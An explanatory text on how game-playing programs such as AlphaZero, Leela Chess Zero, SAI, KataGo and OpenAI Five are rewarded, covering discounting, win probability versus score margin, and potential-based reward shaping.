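At a discount factor of 0.99 the certain win is better, but at 0.98 the program should take the risk. The two lines are equal when γ⁴ = 0.95, or at a discount factor of about 0.987. The faster line gives up 5 per cent of the winning chances to save four moves, and saving four moves justifies giving up at most 3.9 per cent at 0.99 and 7.8 per cent at 0.98. If the remaining 5 per cent were losses on the eleventh move instead of draws, the faster line would be worth only 0.721 at 0.98, and the certain win would be better.

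A discount therefore breaks ties between moves that are certain to win, but it also sets the rate at which the program trades safety for speed. The designer may only have wanted to stop it from wasting time. The discount also shrinks the value of distant results. At 0.99 per move, a certain win 200 moves away is worth only 0.13, which leaves little difference in value between good and bad opening moves. A losing program has a reason to prolong the game, because a later loss is discounted more.

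### The opposition game

In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) tried to make a program win quickly without having to choose such a rate themselves. They tested their method on the opposition game, a simple exercise for teaching chess endgames. The board is 3 squares wide and 9 long, and each player has only a king, which starts on that player's back row. The kings move one square at a time in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opponent's back row, and the game is a draw if nobody has won after 180 moves.

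The game is small enough for a computer to play perfectly. There are nine starting positions, and with perfect play the first player wins from six of them. Some positions also offer a choice between quick and slow wins. In one, one move wins in 11, another wins in 15, and all the others lose.

Schmidt and colleagues compared four rewards:

- The primitive reward is the same as AlphaZero's.
- The hand-tuned reward for a win falls evenly from +1 for an immediate win to 0 at the time limit. A win in 11 moves earns 0.94, and a win in 15 earns 0.92. Losses mirror this, rising from −1 to 0.
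- The rank-based reward is 2f − 1, where f is the share of recent training games that ended worse for the player's side.
- The rank-based reward with a bonus also widens the gap between wins and losses.

The rank-based reward compares each result with those of the 125 games in the last five rounds of training. If a win in 11 moves is better than 100 of those results, f, the fraction it beats, is 0.8 and the reward is +0.6. If the program improves until the same win beats only 50 of them, the reward falls to −0.2. The designer only has to rank the possible results, and the program's recent games determine how much reward each one earns.

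Ranking alone can favor a gamble over a certain win. Suppose that in 100 recent games, all of different lengths, one side won 60 and lost 40. Its slowest win ranks above only the 40 losses and earns −0.20, while its longest loss earns −0.22. A coin toss between the quickest win and the quickest loss would average about −0.01, so a program with this reward should prefer the coin toss to a certain slow win.

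The bonus corrects this by treating each game as half of an imaginary two-game match. The winner of the match gets a full point for winning both games, but only half a point if the lengths of the games decide it. In the same example, the slowest win now earns about +0.10 and the longest loss −0.40. The coin toss averages −0.05, so the certain win is better.

Rank-based rewards keep changing during training, so a network can't simply learn to predict them. Schmidt and colleagues' network instead predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many moves remained if the game ended in a win or a loss. The program then used the latest ranking to convert these predictions into a value.

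After each round of 25 training games, the programs played 18 games against a perfect opponent, two from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored these games with the hand-tuned reward and counted the shortfall from perfect play in demerits. A program would get 0 demerits for playing perfectly and 18 for losing every game immediately.

The programs with the hand-tuned reward soon played perfectly. The program with the rank-based reward played at random at first, because it had no earlier results to compare, but then improved quickly. The bonus sped up learning at the start, but the program that used it took some time to get past a plateau.

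The program plateaued at about 5 demerits because it kept choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed the end of the game, until it reached the time limit and drew. Each of these moves was correct if judged only by whether the position could still be won. The programs with the primitive reward also took time to unlearn such moves, and they never reached 0 demerits because they did not resist for as long as possible in lost positions.

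The comparison favours the hand-tuned reward, because Schmidt and colleagues also used it to score the test. The game is also tiny, with at most 1,404 positions for two kings on 27 squares, including whose turn it is but ignoring the move count. The experiment shows that a program can learn to win quickly from a ranking of results, but not that the method would work in chess or Go. Schmidt and colleagues left more complex games to later work.

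### Predicting how many moves are left

Leela's developers tried a more limited remedy in full chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced a network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. This is an auxiliary target, meaning that the network learns to predict the number of moves but isn't rewarded for reducing it. The developers hoped to use the prediction to find shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", in which the program moves its pieces back and forth in a winning position.

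The search can add a small bonus for moves that shorten a win or delay a loss. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus is at most 0.03 by default and applies only when a position's value is above 0.80 or below −0.80, so it doesn't affect close games. Values run from −1 to +1, so a bonus of 0.03 equals 1.5 percentage points of winning chance if the only other outcome is a loss. Unlike a discount, the bonus lets the program accept only a little extra risk to win sooner, however many moves it would save.

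There is little evidence about how the prediction affects play. In a TalkChess forum discussion titled *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that it did not appear to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling", the players' word for needlessly prolonging a won game.

There is better evidence on whether Leela preserves won and drawn positions. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces and stored it in databases called tablebases. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with perfect play in endgames with three and four pieces, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

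With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. In about 20.6 million four-piece positions it made 714, or roughly one in 29,000. More than half of these, 423, came in endgames where each side had a king and a pawn. Without search, the same network made 20,884 mistakes in those endgames.

Leela did worst in the kinds of position it had probably seen least often in training. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4 per cent of the test positions were draws. The network without search chose a losing move in 2 per cent of those draws, compared with an error rate of 0.15 per cent in the winning positions. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate, and found that the network made more mistakes in groups with fewer positions. They did not count how often such positions appeared in Leela's training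 games, so lack of training is only a plausible explanation.

These tests did not penalise slow wins, so a program could pass every one and still fail to win. It could keep a winning position move after move without ever finishing the game, as the programs on the plateau did in the opposition game. In chess, the 50-move rule would eventually turn such a game into a draw. Haque and colleagues left open how often this would happen to Leela.

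## Probability of winning or size of the win

A game of Go ends with a score in points, but AlphaGo's reward depended only on who won. A win by half a point and a win by 50 points were both worth +1. Go experts noticed that AlphaGo gave away points when it was ahead and made hopeless threats when it was behind. It did both because, once a game is nearly decided, good and bad moves lead to almost the same chance of winning.

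### Careless when ahead, desperate when behind

AlphaGo gained nothing from winning by more points. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2020) reports that Go players who studied its published games found that it often won by a small margin and played endgame moves that lost points. *Winning the Chalkdust coin game*, in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, quotes a remark from the journal *Nature* that AlphaGo "seems to be holding back its power".

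AlphaGo played desperate moves in the fourth game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the only one of the five games that Lee won. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily answer. Such moves either lose points or use up later opportunities.

Suppose a player makes a mistake that costs two points. The table gives illustrative figures for its effect on the chance of winning:

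| Position | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 27% |
| Ten points ahead | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Ten points behind | 0.7% | 0.2% |

In an even game, the mistake lowers the probability of winning by 23 percentage points, which a strong program will easily detect. With a ten-point lead, the drop is about one percentage point, and with a ten-point deficit it is about half a percentage point. Errors in the program's estimates can be larger than either of these smaller drops.

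Near the end of a won game, a certain win by eight points and a certain win by ten are both worth +1. Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network gave them before the search. Training does not reward the larger win, so the program may well play the move that wins by eight.

Kierulf, whose own program is called SmartGo, explains the desperate moves by the way the search averages its results. AlphaGo's search could find the right answer to a threat, but it also simulated games in which the opponent played elsewhere. Suppose an ordinary move wins 2 per cent of the time. A threat wins 1 per cent of the time if the opponent answers it and 60 per cent if the opponent ignores it. If 5 per cent of the simulations ignore it, the threat's average is

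0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 4%

The threat looks twice as good as the ordinary move, but against a competent opponent it is only half as good. The same error would do no harm in a close game. If the threat won 45 per cent of the time when answered and 95 per cent when ignored, its average would be 47.5 per cent. The program would still play the ordinary move if that won 50 per cent of the time.

Kierulf argues that the search should assume the best reply here instead of averaging over possible replies, because whether an opponent answers a threat is not a matter of chance. He wrote this explanation on the day of the game, as an outsider without access to AlphaGo's calculations, but it fits what DeepMind had published about the search.

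### Where the two objectives disagree

Maximising the margin looks like an obvious remedy, since every point would then count. It also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a player can choose between two moves:

- Move A wins by 0.5 points 99 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 0.5.
- Move B wins by 20.5 points 80 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5.

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays A. The average margins are

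A: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49

B: 0.80 × 20.5 − 0.20 × 10.5 = 14.3

A program that maximises the average margin therefore plays B and loses 20 times as often. Morandin and colleagues expect a program that averages margins in its search to play worse, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

The two objectives conflict only when results are uncertain. If both sides played perfectly, each move would lead to one known margin, and the move with the largest margin would also win whenever a win was possible. Real programs average over uncertain results, so when they maximize margin, the size of each possible win or loss affects their choice.

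Chalkdust's coin game shows how much the two objectives can differ. The player has ten turns and may toss up to ten coins on each, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail. The opponent finishes with exactly 5 points. Since the coins are fair, every strategy gives the player an average score of 0, so a player who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer any of them.

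The chance of winning does depend on the strategy. A player who tosses all 100 coins wins 31 per cent of the time. The best strategy wins 51 per cent of the time by tossing many coins when behind and none after reaching 6 points. It usually leads to a narrow win or a heavy loss.

It therefore makes sense for a player who only wants to win to take risks when behind and give up points to protect a lead. AlphaGo's threats against Lee were different, because they could succeed only if a strong player overlooked an easy reply. Some of its careless endgame moves may not have made its lead any safer either.

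### A program trained on the margin

Many Go programmers believed that training on the margin would not work, but nobody had published a direct test before *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022). The paper used a 9 by 9 board and started from Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero. It replaced the outcome z with the final margin divided by 81, the number of points on the board. The network learned to predict this number, and the search maximised it.

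The program, Leela Zero Score, played 1.4 million training games. The team enlarged its network four times when progress stalled, and raised the number of simulations per move from 100 to 400 in stages. The program became a competent player with an unusual style.

Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, beat the final version 14 games to 1. The program used 400 simulations per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five. Its only win came at the higher setting, although it had a clear advantage in several other games. The program attacked directly, seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result, and failed to foresee sacrifices by Metta. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result.

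Pasqualini and colleagues also tested Leela Zero Score against versions of SAI, a program that learns from wins and losses and was built by largely the same team. The final version of Leela Zero Score won 92.5 per cent of its games against a SAI network rated about 2,500, 48 per cent against one rated about 3,000, and 15.5 per cent against one rated about 3,500. After similar amounts of training, SAI was about 1,500 Elo points stronger. By the Elo formula, Leela Zero Score would win about one game in 5,600 with a gap that large.

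That last figure is an extrapolation, and the ratings are rough. In an earlier test, the final version lost every game to another SAI network also rated 3,500.

One would expect this overreaching from a program that prefers move B to move A. The training loss may have added to the problem. If the network predicts a win by half a point and the game ends in a loss by half a point, the prediction is off by one point, or 1/81 on the program's scale, and the squared error is only 0.00015. An error of 40 points gives a squared error of 0.24, about 1,600 times as much. Training therefore does little to make the network distinguish a narrow win from a narrow loss.

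The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the margin reward reduces playing strength, because Pasqualini and colleagues trained the program only once and changed several other things along with the reward. They switched off resignation and changed the rules for passing, since a program rewarded for points can gain by continuing a game it has already won. SAI also trained with many values of komi and sometimes started new games from the middle of old ones.

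The two runs also differed in how a new network replaced the old one. Leela Zero Score kept a test like AlphaGo Zero's, in which the new network had to win at least 55 per cent of 400 games, whatever the margins. A network that won by more points but no more often would fail. Training stopped after 40 failures in a row, so the test may partly explain why progress ended early. In the SAI run used for comparison, each new network took over automatically.

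The scale of the reward may also have mattered. Pasqualini and colleagues divided the margin by 81 to keep changes to the search code small, so one point changes the value of a move by only 0.012, and the exploration bonus can outweigh differences that small. They do not describe adjusting the bonus.

### SAI: a chance of winning for every komi

An older method makes a program take points into account without rewarding the margin. SmartGo adjusts the komi in its calculations until it has a good chance of winning, then looks for the move most likely to win under that komi. If it is 20 points behind, for example, it might give itself 20 extra points. It then keeps playing sensible moves in case the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf thought this would not work well for AlphaGo, whose network estimated which side was winning but not by how much.

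SAI's network does estimate this. In place of a single value, it predicts two numbers, α and β, which give the chance of winning for any number of bonus points x:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The number α is the player's expected lead on the board before komi. If x equals −α, the bonus cancels the lead and the chance of winning is 50 per cent. The number β measures how certain the lead is. When β is high, a small change in the bonus can turn a likely win into a likely loss.

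Suppose Black is 17.5 points ahead on the board and komi is 7.5. For Black, α is 17.5 and x is −7.5, so the lead after komi is ten points. With β = 0.5, Black's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3 per cent. A mistake that loses two points reduces it to 98.2 per cent, as in the table above. If the program calculates with a komi of 17.5, the same mistake reduces the chance from 50 to 27 per cent, so the search can easily detect it. Morandin and colleagues compare the flat ends of the curve to vanishing gradients, a problem in neural network training where the signal for improvement becomes too small to be useful.

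#### Learning two numbers from one result

SAI still learns only from wins and losses. A finished game shows who won at one value of komi, and many combinations of α and β could explain that result. Morandin and colleagues therefore varied the komi at the start of training games. They also branched new games from about 2 per cent of positions, changing the komi so that the network estimated an even chance for each side.

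For instance, if Black was 20 points ahead midway through a game, a branch from that position might give White a komi of about 20. Branching produced natural positions with extreme komi, which would make little sense on an empty board. In earlier experiments on a 7×7 board, the team could not get accurate values of α and β without branching.

#### Changing the target during play

The user sets how much SAI plays for a larger win with two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and μ. If both are 0, SAI uses the real komi and plays only to win. If both are 1, it always calculates with a komi that makes the current position even, so it plays for every point it can get.

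For settings in between, SAI averages the chance of winning over a range of bonuses, running from x_μ to x_λ. It finds each end of the range from the current chance of winning, p:

chance of winning at x_θ = θ × 0.5 + (1 − θ) × p, where θ is either μ or λ

In the position where Black is ten points ahead after komi, with μ = 0 and λ = 0.5, the range starts at the real komi, where Black's chance of winning is 99.3 per cent. It ends where Black gives up another 7.8 points, which lowers that chance to about 74.7 per cent, halfway between 99.3 and 50. The program therefore looks for moves that do well on average over all targets from winning at all to winning by 7.8 points.

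SAI sets this range once, at the position where the search begins. Choosing a new range for every position in the search would mask blunders. If a line of play lost the ten-point lead, the program would be behind at the end of that line and would give itself bonus points to make up for it.

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings with three strong networks on a 9 by 9 board, at 400 games per setting. In the tests below, SAI played for extra points only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50 per cent. The results are averages over the three networks for games SAI played as White. The weaker opponent was better than a strong amateur but not as good as a professional.

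| λ, μ | Wins against itself | Average winning margin | Wins against weaker network | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

The mildest setting more than doubled the margin against the weaker network with no measurable drop in wins, but it lowered the win rate by five percentage points against an equal opponent. The ambitious settings reduced wins much more, as the choice between moves A and B would suggest. The margins come only from games that SAI won, so they leave out any heavy defeats that the riskier play caused.

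The team also checked whether SAI wasted fewer points in the endgame. Two strong amateurs examined 20 wins by Leela Zero and 20 by SAI with λ = 1 and μ = 0, all against the same weaker network, without knowing which program had played which game. They found no wasteful moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. Leela Zero was still the stronger program, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI at these settings.

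### KataGo's score utility

SAI predicts the chance of winning at different values of komi. KataGo predicts the final score as well as the chance of winning. The score prediction was originally a training aid, but KataGo's search also uses it to give some weight to points when evaluating moves.

Wu expresses this as a utility, a number attached to each possible result so that the program can choose the move with the highest average. For a final margin of x points, the utility is

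u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second, the score term, uses the function arctan, which rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so the term always stays between −c and +c. The constant c sets how much points matter. Wu used 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The width of the board, b, is 19 on a full board and sets how quickly the score term levels off. The score term is zero when the margin is x₀.

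For moves A and B, with c = 0.4, b = 19 and x₀ = 0, the averages are:

| Move | Win term | Score term | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.142 | 0.742 |

KataGo would therefore choose A, as a program that only maximised its chance of winning would. The difference in the win term is 0.38, and the score term makes up only 0.135 of it. B would come out ahead only if c were above about 1.12. (In practice KataGo does not know the exact chance of each margin. It calculates the average score term from a predicted mean and spread, as if the possible scores followed a bell curve.)

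The score term breaks ties between moves that are equally likely to win, and it can also make KataGo prefer a slightly riskier move that gains more points. Near x₀ on a full-size board, one extra point adds about 0.013 to the utility, the same as 0.67 percentage points of winning chance. KataGo should therefore accept a one-percentage-point higher risk of losing to gain three points, but not to gain one.

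#### Why x₀ moves

At the start of every search, KataGo sets x₀ to the average final margin that its network predicts for the current position. Without this step, the score term would have little effect in the positions where it is most useful. Suppose KataGo is almost certain to lose, by 40 points after one move and by 35 after another. With x₀ fixed at 0, both results lie on the flat part of the curve, and the score term is only 0.014 higher for the better move. With x₀ at −40, the difference is 0.066, nearly five times as much.

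Because the curve flattens on both sides of x₀, an unlikely gain or loss of 60 points also has little effect on the program's choice of moves. Leela Zero Score maximized the average margin instead, so its reward kept growing at the same rate up to a win by the whole board.

KataGo keeps x₀ fixed during a search so that it compares all moves on the same scale, but the utility of the same final result can change between searches. A win by 10 points has a score term of +0.12 if KataGo predicted an even game, and −0.21 if it predicted a win by 30. Either way, a guaranteed win is still much better than a loss.

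KataGo learns to predict the winner from the result of the game alone. Its preference for points comes from the search, and the network learns that preference by copying the search's choice of moves. KataGo therefore has no single fixed reward that covers both winning and points.

### Handicap games

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, so White begins far behind. If a program playing White only estimates its chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, nearly every move appears to lose, as happened with AlphaGo against Lee.

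Morandin and colleagues tested whether SAI does better here when its target is adjusted as if it were less far behind, and found that this sometimes helped, but not reliably. Its three strong networks played White on a 9 by 9 board against the weaker network, which received two stones. Even with a komi of 8.5, two of the three won less than 5 per cent of their games at normal settings. With λ = 0.5, these two won 12.0 and 22.5 per cent. The third, which had done better at normal settings, did not improve. Raising λ to 1 brought no further gain, and results at other handicaps were mixed.

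SAI could also overcome smaller handicaps without changing its target. In May 2019 it won four of five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength. In one of its wins, it played Black and gave Oh a komi of 13.5, six points more than usual. Both λ and μ were 0 in these games. SAI's training on many values of komi was probably enough, since a game with a six-point handicap could still be won.

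KataGo's training prepares it for handicap games. In 5 per cent of the training games, Wu gave Black up to three extra free moves, with three allowed only on the full board. In 90 per cent of these handicap games, the program adjusted the komi to compensate White. The other 10 per cent gave it practice in very uneven positions.

According to its documentation, KataGo uses the score term to play well when far behind in handicap games and to reduce careless endgame play when winning. The mathematics supports both aims, but Wu did not remove the score term alone in any of the comparison runs, so they do not show how much it contributes.

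KataGo's developers later found that the side receiving the handicap needed different treatment. KataGo's release notes, *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, describe a March 2020 change that makes the program play more solidly as Black in these games. The change uses a setting that represents a difference in strength between the players, rather than changing the value of a point. The developers expected this to make the program much stronger, but thought users could do better still by tuning the setting to a particular opponent.

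### KataGo in the endgame

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo's endgame play with perfect play. Their puzzles divide the board into small separate areas, so another program can calculate the best moves exactly. They started from 22 difficult problems in a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play, and created easier positions by playing out solutions to some of them.

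In these easier positions, KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of its games against the exact program, using 500 simulations per move. On the original problems, using 100 simulations, it found a correct move only 73.6 per cent of the time. The strongest network's success rate rose and then fell as the search grew from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search.

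Husna and Müller also tested whether KataGo found the move with the best incentive, a measure of how much a move improves a player's position in its own area of the board. Where one move had a better incentive than all others, KataGo chose it 85.0 per cent of the time in the easier positions, but chose some winning move 97.6 per cent of the time. They suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and has not learned small differences between moves.

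These figures do not show that KataGo was giving away points, because if perfect play wins by exactly half a point, every move that preserves the win also preserves the best possible score against a perfect opponent. A test of the score term would need positions where a player can win by different amounts, as in the games that the two amateurs judged for SAI. The puzzles show that adding points to the objective doesn't make a program's endgame exact. KataGo had the most trouble with long corridors of territory, where several moves have nearly equal value, and it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

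### One network, several objectives

SAI and KataGo can change what they aim for without retraining, because the search applies a formula to the network's predictions. Leela Chess Zero can do the same with its separate predictions for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

KataGo's users can change several parts of that formula. A forum discussion, *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022), lists settings for the weight of winning, for two score terms (one with a fixed centre and one with a moving centre), and for how the moving centre behaves. Users can give points more weight to study endgames, or remove the score terms if they only want to win.

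However, the formula has to match the prediction. KataGo can express how far ahead a player is as the average final margin or as the lead, which is the number of points that would have to change hands through komi to make the game even. The developers added the lead in January 2020. If Black is equally likely to win by 30.5 points or lose by 10.5, the average margin is 10 points in Black's favour, but the lead is zero because the game is already even.

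The lead is often easier for human players to interpret. But Wu, writing as lightvector in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, kept the average margin in the utility calculation out of concern that replacing it would undermine the mathematics. The score term assigns a value to each final result, so it needs a prediction of how the game will end. An early bug could also make KataGo report a lead of about 70 points when the true lead was over 100.

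As with Leela's draw setting, changing the formula does not change what the network learned from its training games. Morandin and colleagues kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1 in most of SAI's training games, because high values made the program weaker. Even when a user asks for the largest possible margin, SAI therefore relies on predictions and move probabilities learned from games in which both sides mainly tried to win.

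KataGo has kept its flexible design through several generations, with one network that predicts score and territory, plays handicap games, and handles many board sizes and sets of rules. In August 2026 its main training run began to use transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

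## Rewards for progress before the end of the game

Whether a program plays for wins or for points, the training process scores a game only when it is over. Researchers call such a reward sparse. It does not show which of the hundreds of moves in a game of Go decided the result. Reward shaping makes it easier to work this out, a task known as credit assignment, by adding rewards for progress during the game, such as capturing a piece. But a program may learn to collect these rewards without winning.

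### Captured pieces and the final result

Sutton and Barto argue in their textbook that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for progress such as taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and still lose. Suppose a program receives +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and +0.1 for each pawn's worth of material it captures. It would receive 2.5 − 1 = +1.5 for capturing 25 pawns' worth and losing, but only +1 for giving checkmate without capturing anything.

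One of the first learning programs, which Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s to play checkers (draughts), judged its play by material. It rated positions by adding up weighted features, and it learned by moving its rating of each position towards the rating that a search produced a little later in the game. It did not learn from the result of the game. A program trained this way could make its ratings agree perfectly by rating every position as 0, so Samuel gave one feature, the piece advantage, a large weight that learning could not change. This feature compared the number of pieces on each side, counting kings (pieces that have crossed the board) for more.

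Sutton and Barto point out that the goal of Samuel's checkers program was in effect to get ahead on pieces. A player who is ahead on pieces usually wins, and the program became a better-than-average player. But the fixed weight on piece advantage made useless ratings of positions less likely without ruling them out, and Samuel found that long periods of self-play could make the program worse.

AlphaZero's designers did not give it a value for any piece, so it had to learn how much pieces matter from the results of its games. Tomašev and colleagues found that the value of a piece depends on the rules. In the variant with sideways pawn moves, a designer who rewarded captures according to the usual piece values would have set too large a reward for capturing knights.

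Even in ordinary chess, a piece's value depends on the position. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. A reward for material would have counted against each of these sacrifices.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which bonuses a designer can safely add. Klassen (2016) uses a small example in lecture slides on the paper to show how other bonuses fail. A bicycle has to travel along a row of four squares to a goal just beyond the last one. Each move between squares earns −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. The direct route from the first square therefore earns −3 + 100 = 97.

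To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move forward between squares. The direct route now earns 106. But a move forward followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = +1, so the bicycle can earn any amount by going back and forth, and it always does better to continue than to finish. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) saw something similar when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

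The designer can fix this by taking the bonus back when the program undoes its progress. The designer gives each square a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. If the squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the program still earns a bonus of 3 for a move forward, but now loses an extra 3 for a move back. Going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus. If the goal also has a potential of 9, the program earns exactly 9 in bonuses on any route from the first square to the goal, however many detours it takes.

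In general, the designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every position s. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, or 1 if there is no discount. Suppose a game passes through the positions s₀, s₁, and so on up to the final position s_T. With later bonuses discounted like any other reward, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

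The potential of every position between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potential at the end of the game is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The program cannot influence the starting position, so every policy receives the same total bonus, and the bonus does not change which policy is best.

The same argument applies from any later position. Write Q(s, a) for the expected reward after move a in position s. With the bonus it becomes

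Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount is the same for every move, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

In chess, the potential might be 0.1 times the program's lead in material, with no discount. If the program wins a knight, it receives +0.3. If it then loses a pawn, it receives −0.1. When the game ends, the potential drops from 0.2 to 0 and the program receives −0.2. The bonuses add up to zero, so a lost game is still worth −1. A program that sacrifices a rook and then gives checkmate receives −0.5 for the sacrifice and +0.5 when the game ends, along with the +1 for winning.

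The potential has to be 0 at the end of every game, a condition that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists. The bicycle task did not need this condition because it had only one finishing place and no discount. A chess game can end in many positions, and a potential that kept its value at the end would reward the program for finishing with more pieces.

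When rewards are discounted, a program can receive positive bonuses for going round in a loop. If γ is 0.99 and every position in the loop has a potential of −1, each move earns −0.99 + 1 = +0.01. Even if the loop goes on forever, the discounted bonuses add up to 1, the same total the program would receive by going straight to the end of the game. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that "no policy can raise its shaped return by looping".

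Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between positions does not have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows enough about a particular game may still find a bonus of another form that leaves the best policy for that game unchanged.

The total bonus is the same for every policy, but shaping still helps because the program receives information sooner. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial estimates of value. In the noughts and crosses program, this would mean filling the table with a designer's guesses instead of 0.5. The best potential would be the true value of each position, which would leave almost nothing to learn. A poor one slows learning because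 the program first has to correct the designer's mistakes.

### Shaping when there is an opponent

The theorem applies to a single learner in an environment whose rules don't change. In self-play, the opponent changes during training, so there may be no single best policy. The usual goal is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based bonuses leave the equilibria of a game unchanged. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the remaining player faces a single-player problem, and the bonus changes the expected reward of all its strategies by the same amount, so its best reply stays the same. This is true for each player. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic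 Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) independently proved the same result and added the converse, that any other kind of bonus can change the equilibria of some games. Each player can have a different potential, as long as every potential is 0 when the game ends.

In a program like AlphaZero, the two players' potentials would also have to be negatives of each other, because the search finds the opponent's value by changing the sign. A lead in material meets this condition, since a lead of three pawns for White is a deficit of three for Black.

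Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two cooperating players. The first player can choose a safe option worth 9. Otherwise each player picks one of two actions, and they earn 10 if they pick the same one and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the players learned to coordinate in 72 per cent of cases. A helpful potential raised this to 100 per cent. A potential that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0, but the players settled on the safe option, which is also an equilibrium.

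Devlin and Kudenko also tried a bonus that was not based on a potential, giving the players 30 for reaching the mismatch. The players learned to mismatch every time, although this lost them 10 points in the original game.

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, all equilibria have the same value, so it matters less which one the players reach. But neither proof guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, and real programs stop learning long before they play perfectly. So even a bonus based on a potential can change how a trained program plays.

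### Hand-made rewards in Dota 2

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 with many hand-made rewards. Two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for the program. The researchers chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. The table shows some of the rewards.

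| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, so Berner and colleagues gave the kill itself a negative reward to reduce the total. Designers have to consider how rewards for progress add up, because they often overlap like this.

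To make the rewards zero-sum, the developers subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. A hero that gains 100 gold receives 0.6, and each enemy receives −0.12. Without this step, both teams could have earned more by letting each other collect gold.

Heroes become much stronger during a game, so they collect far more rewards near the end. To stop these later rewards from outweighing the early ones, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Destroying a barracks is worth 6 at the start of the game, more than a win, but about 1.3 after half an hour.

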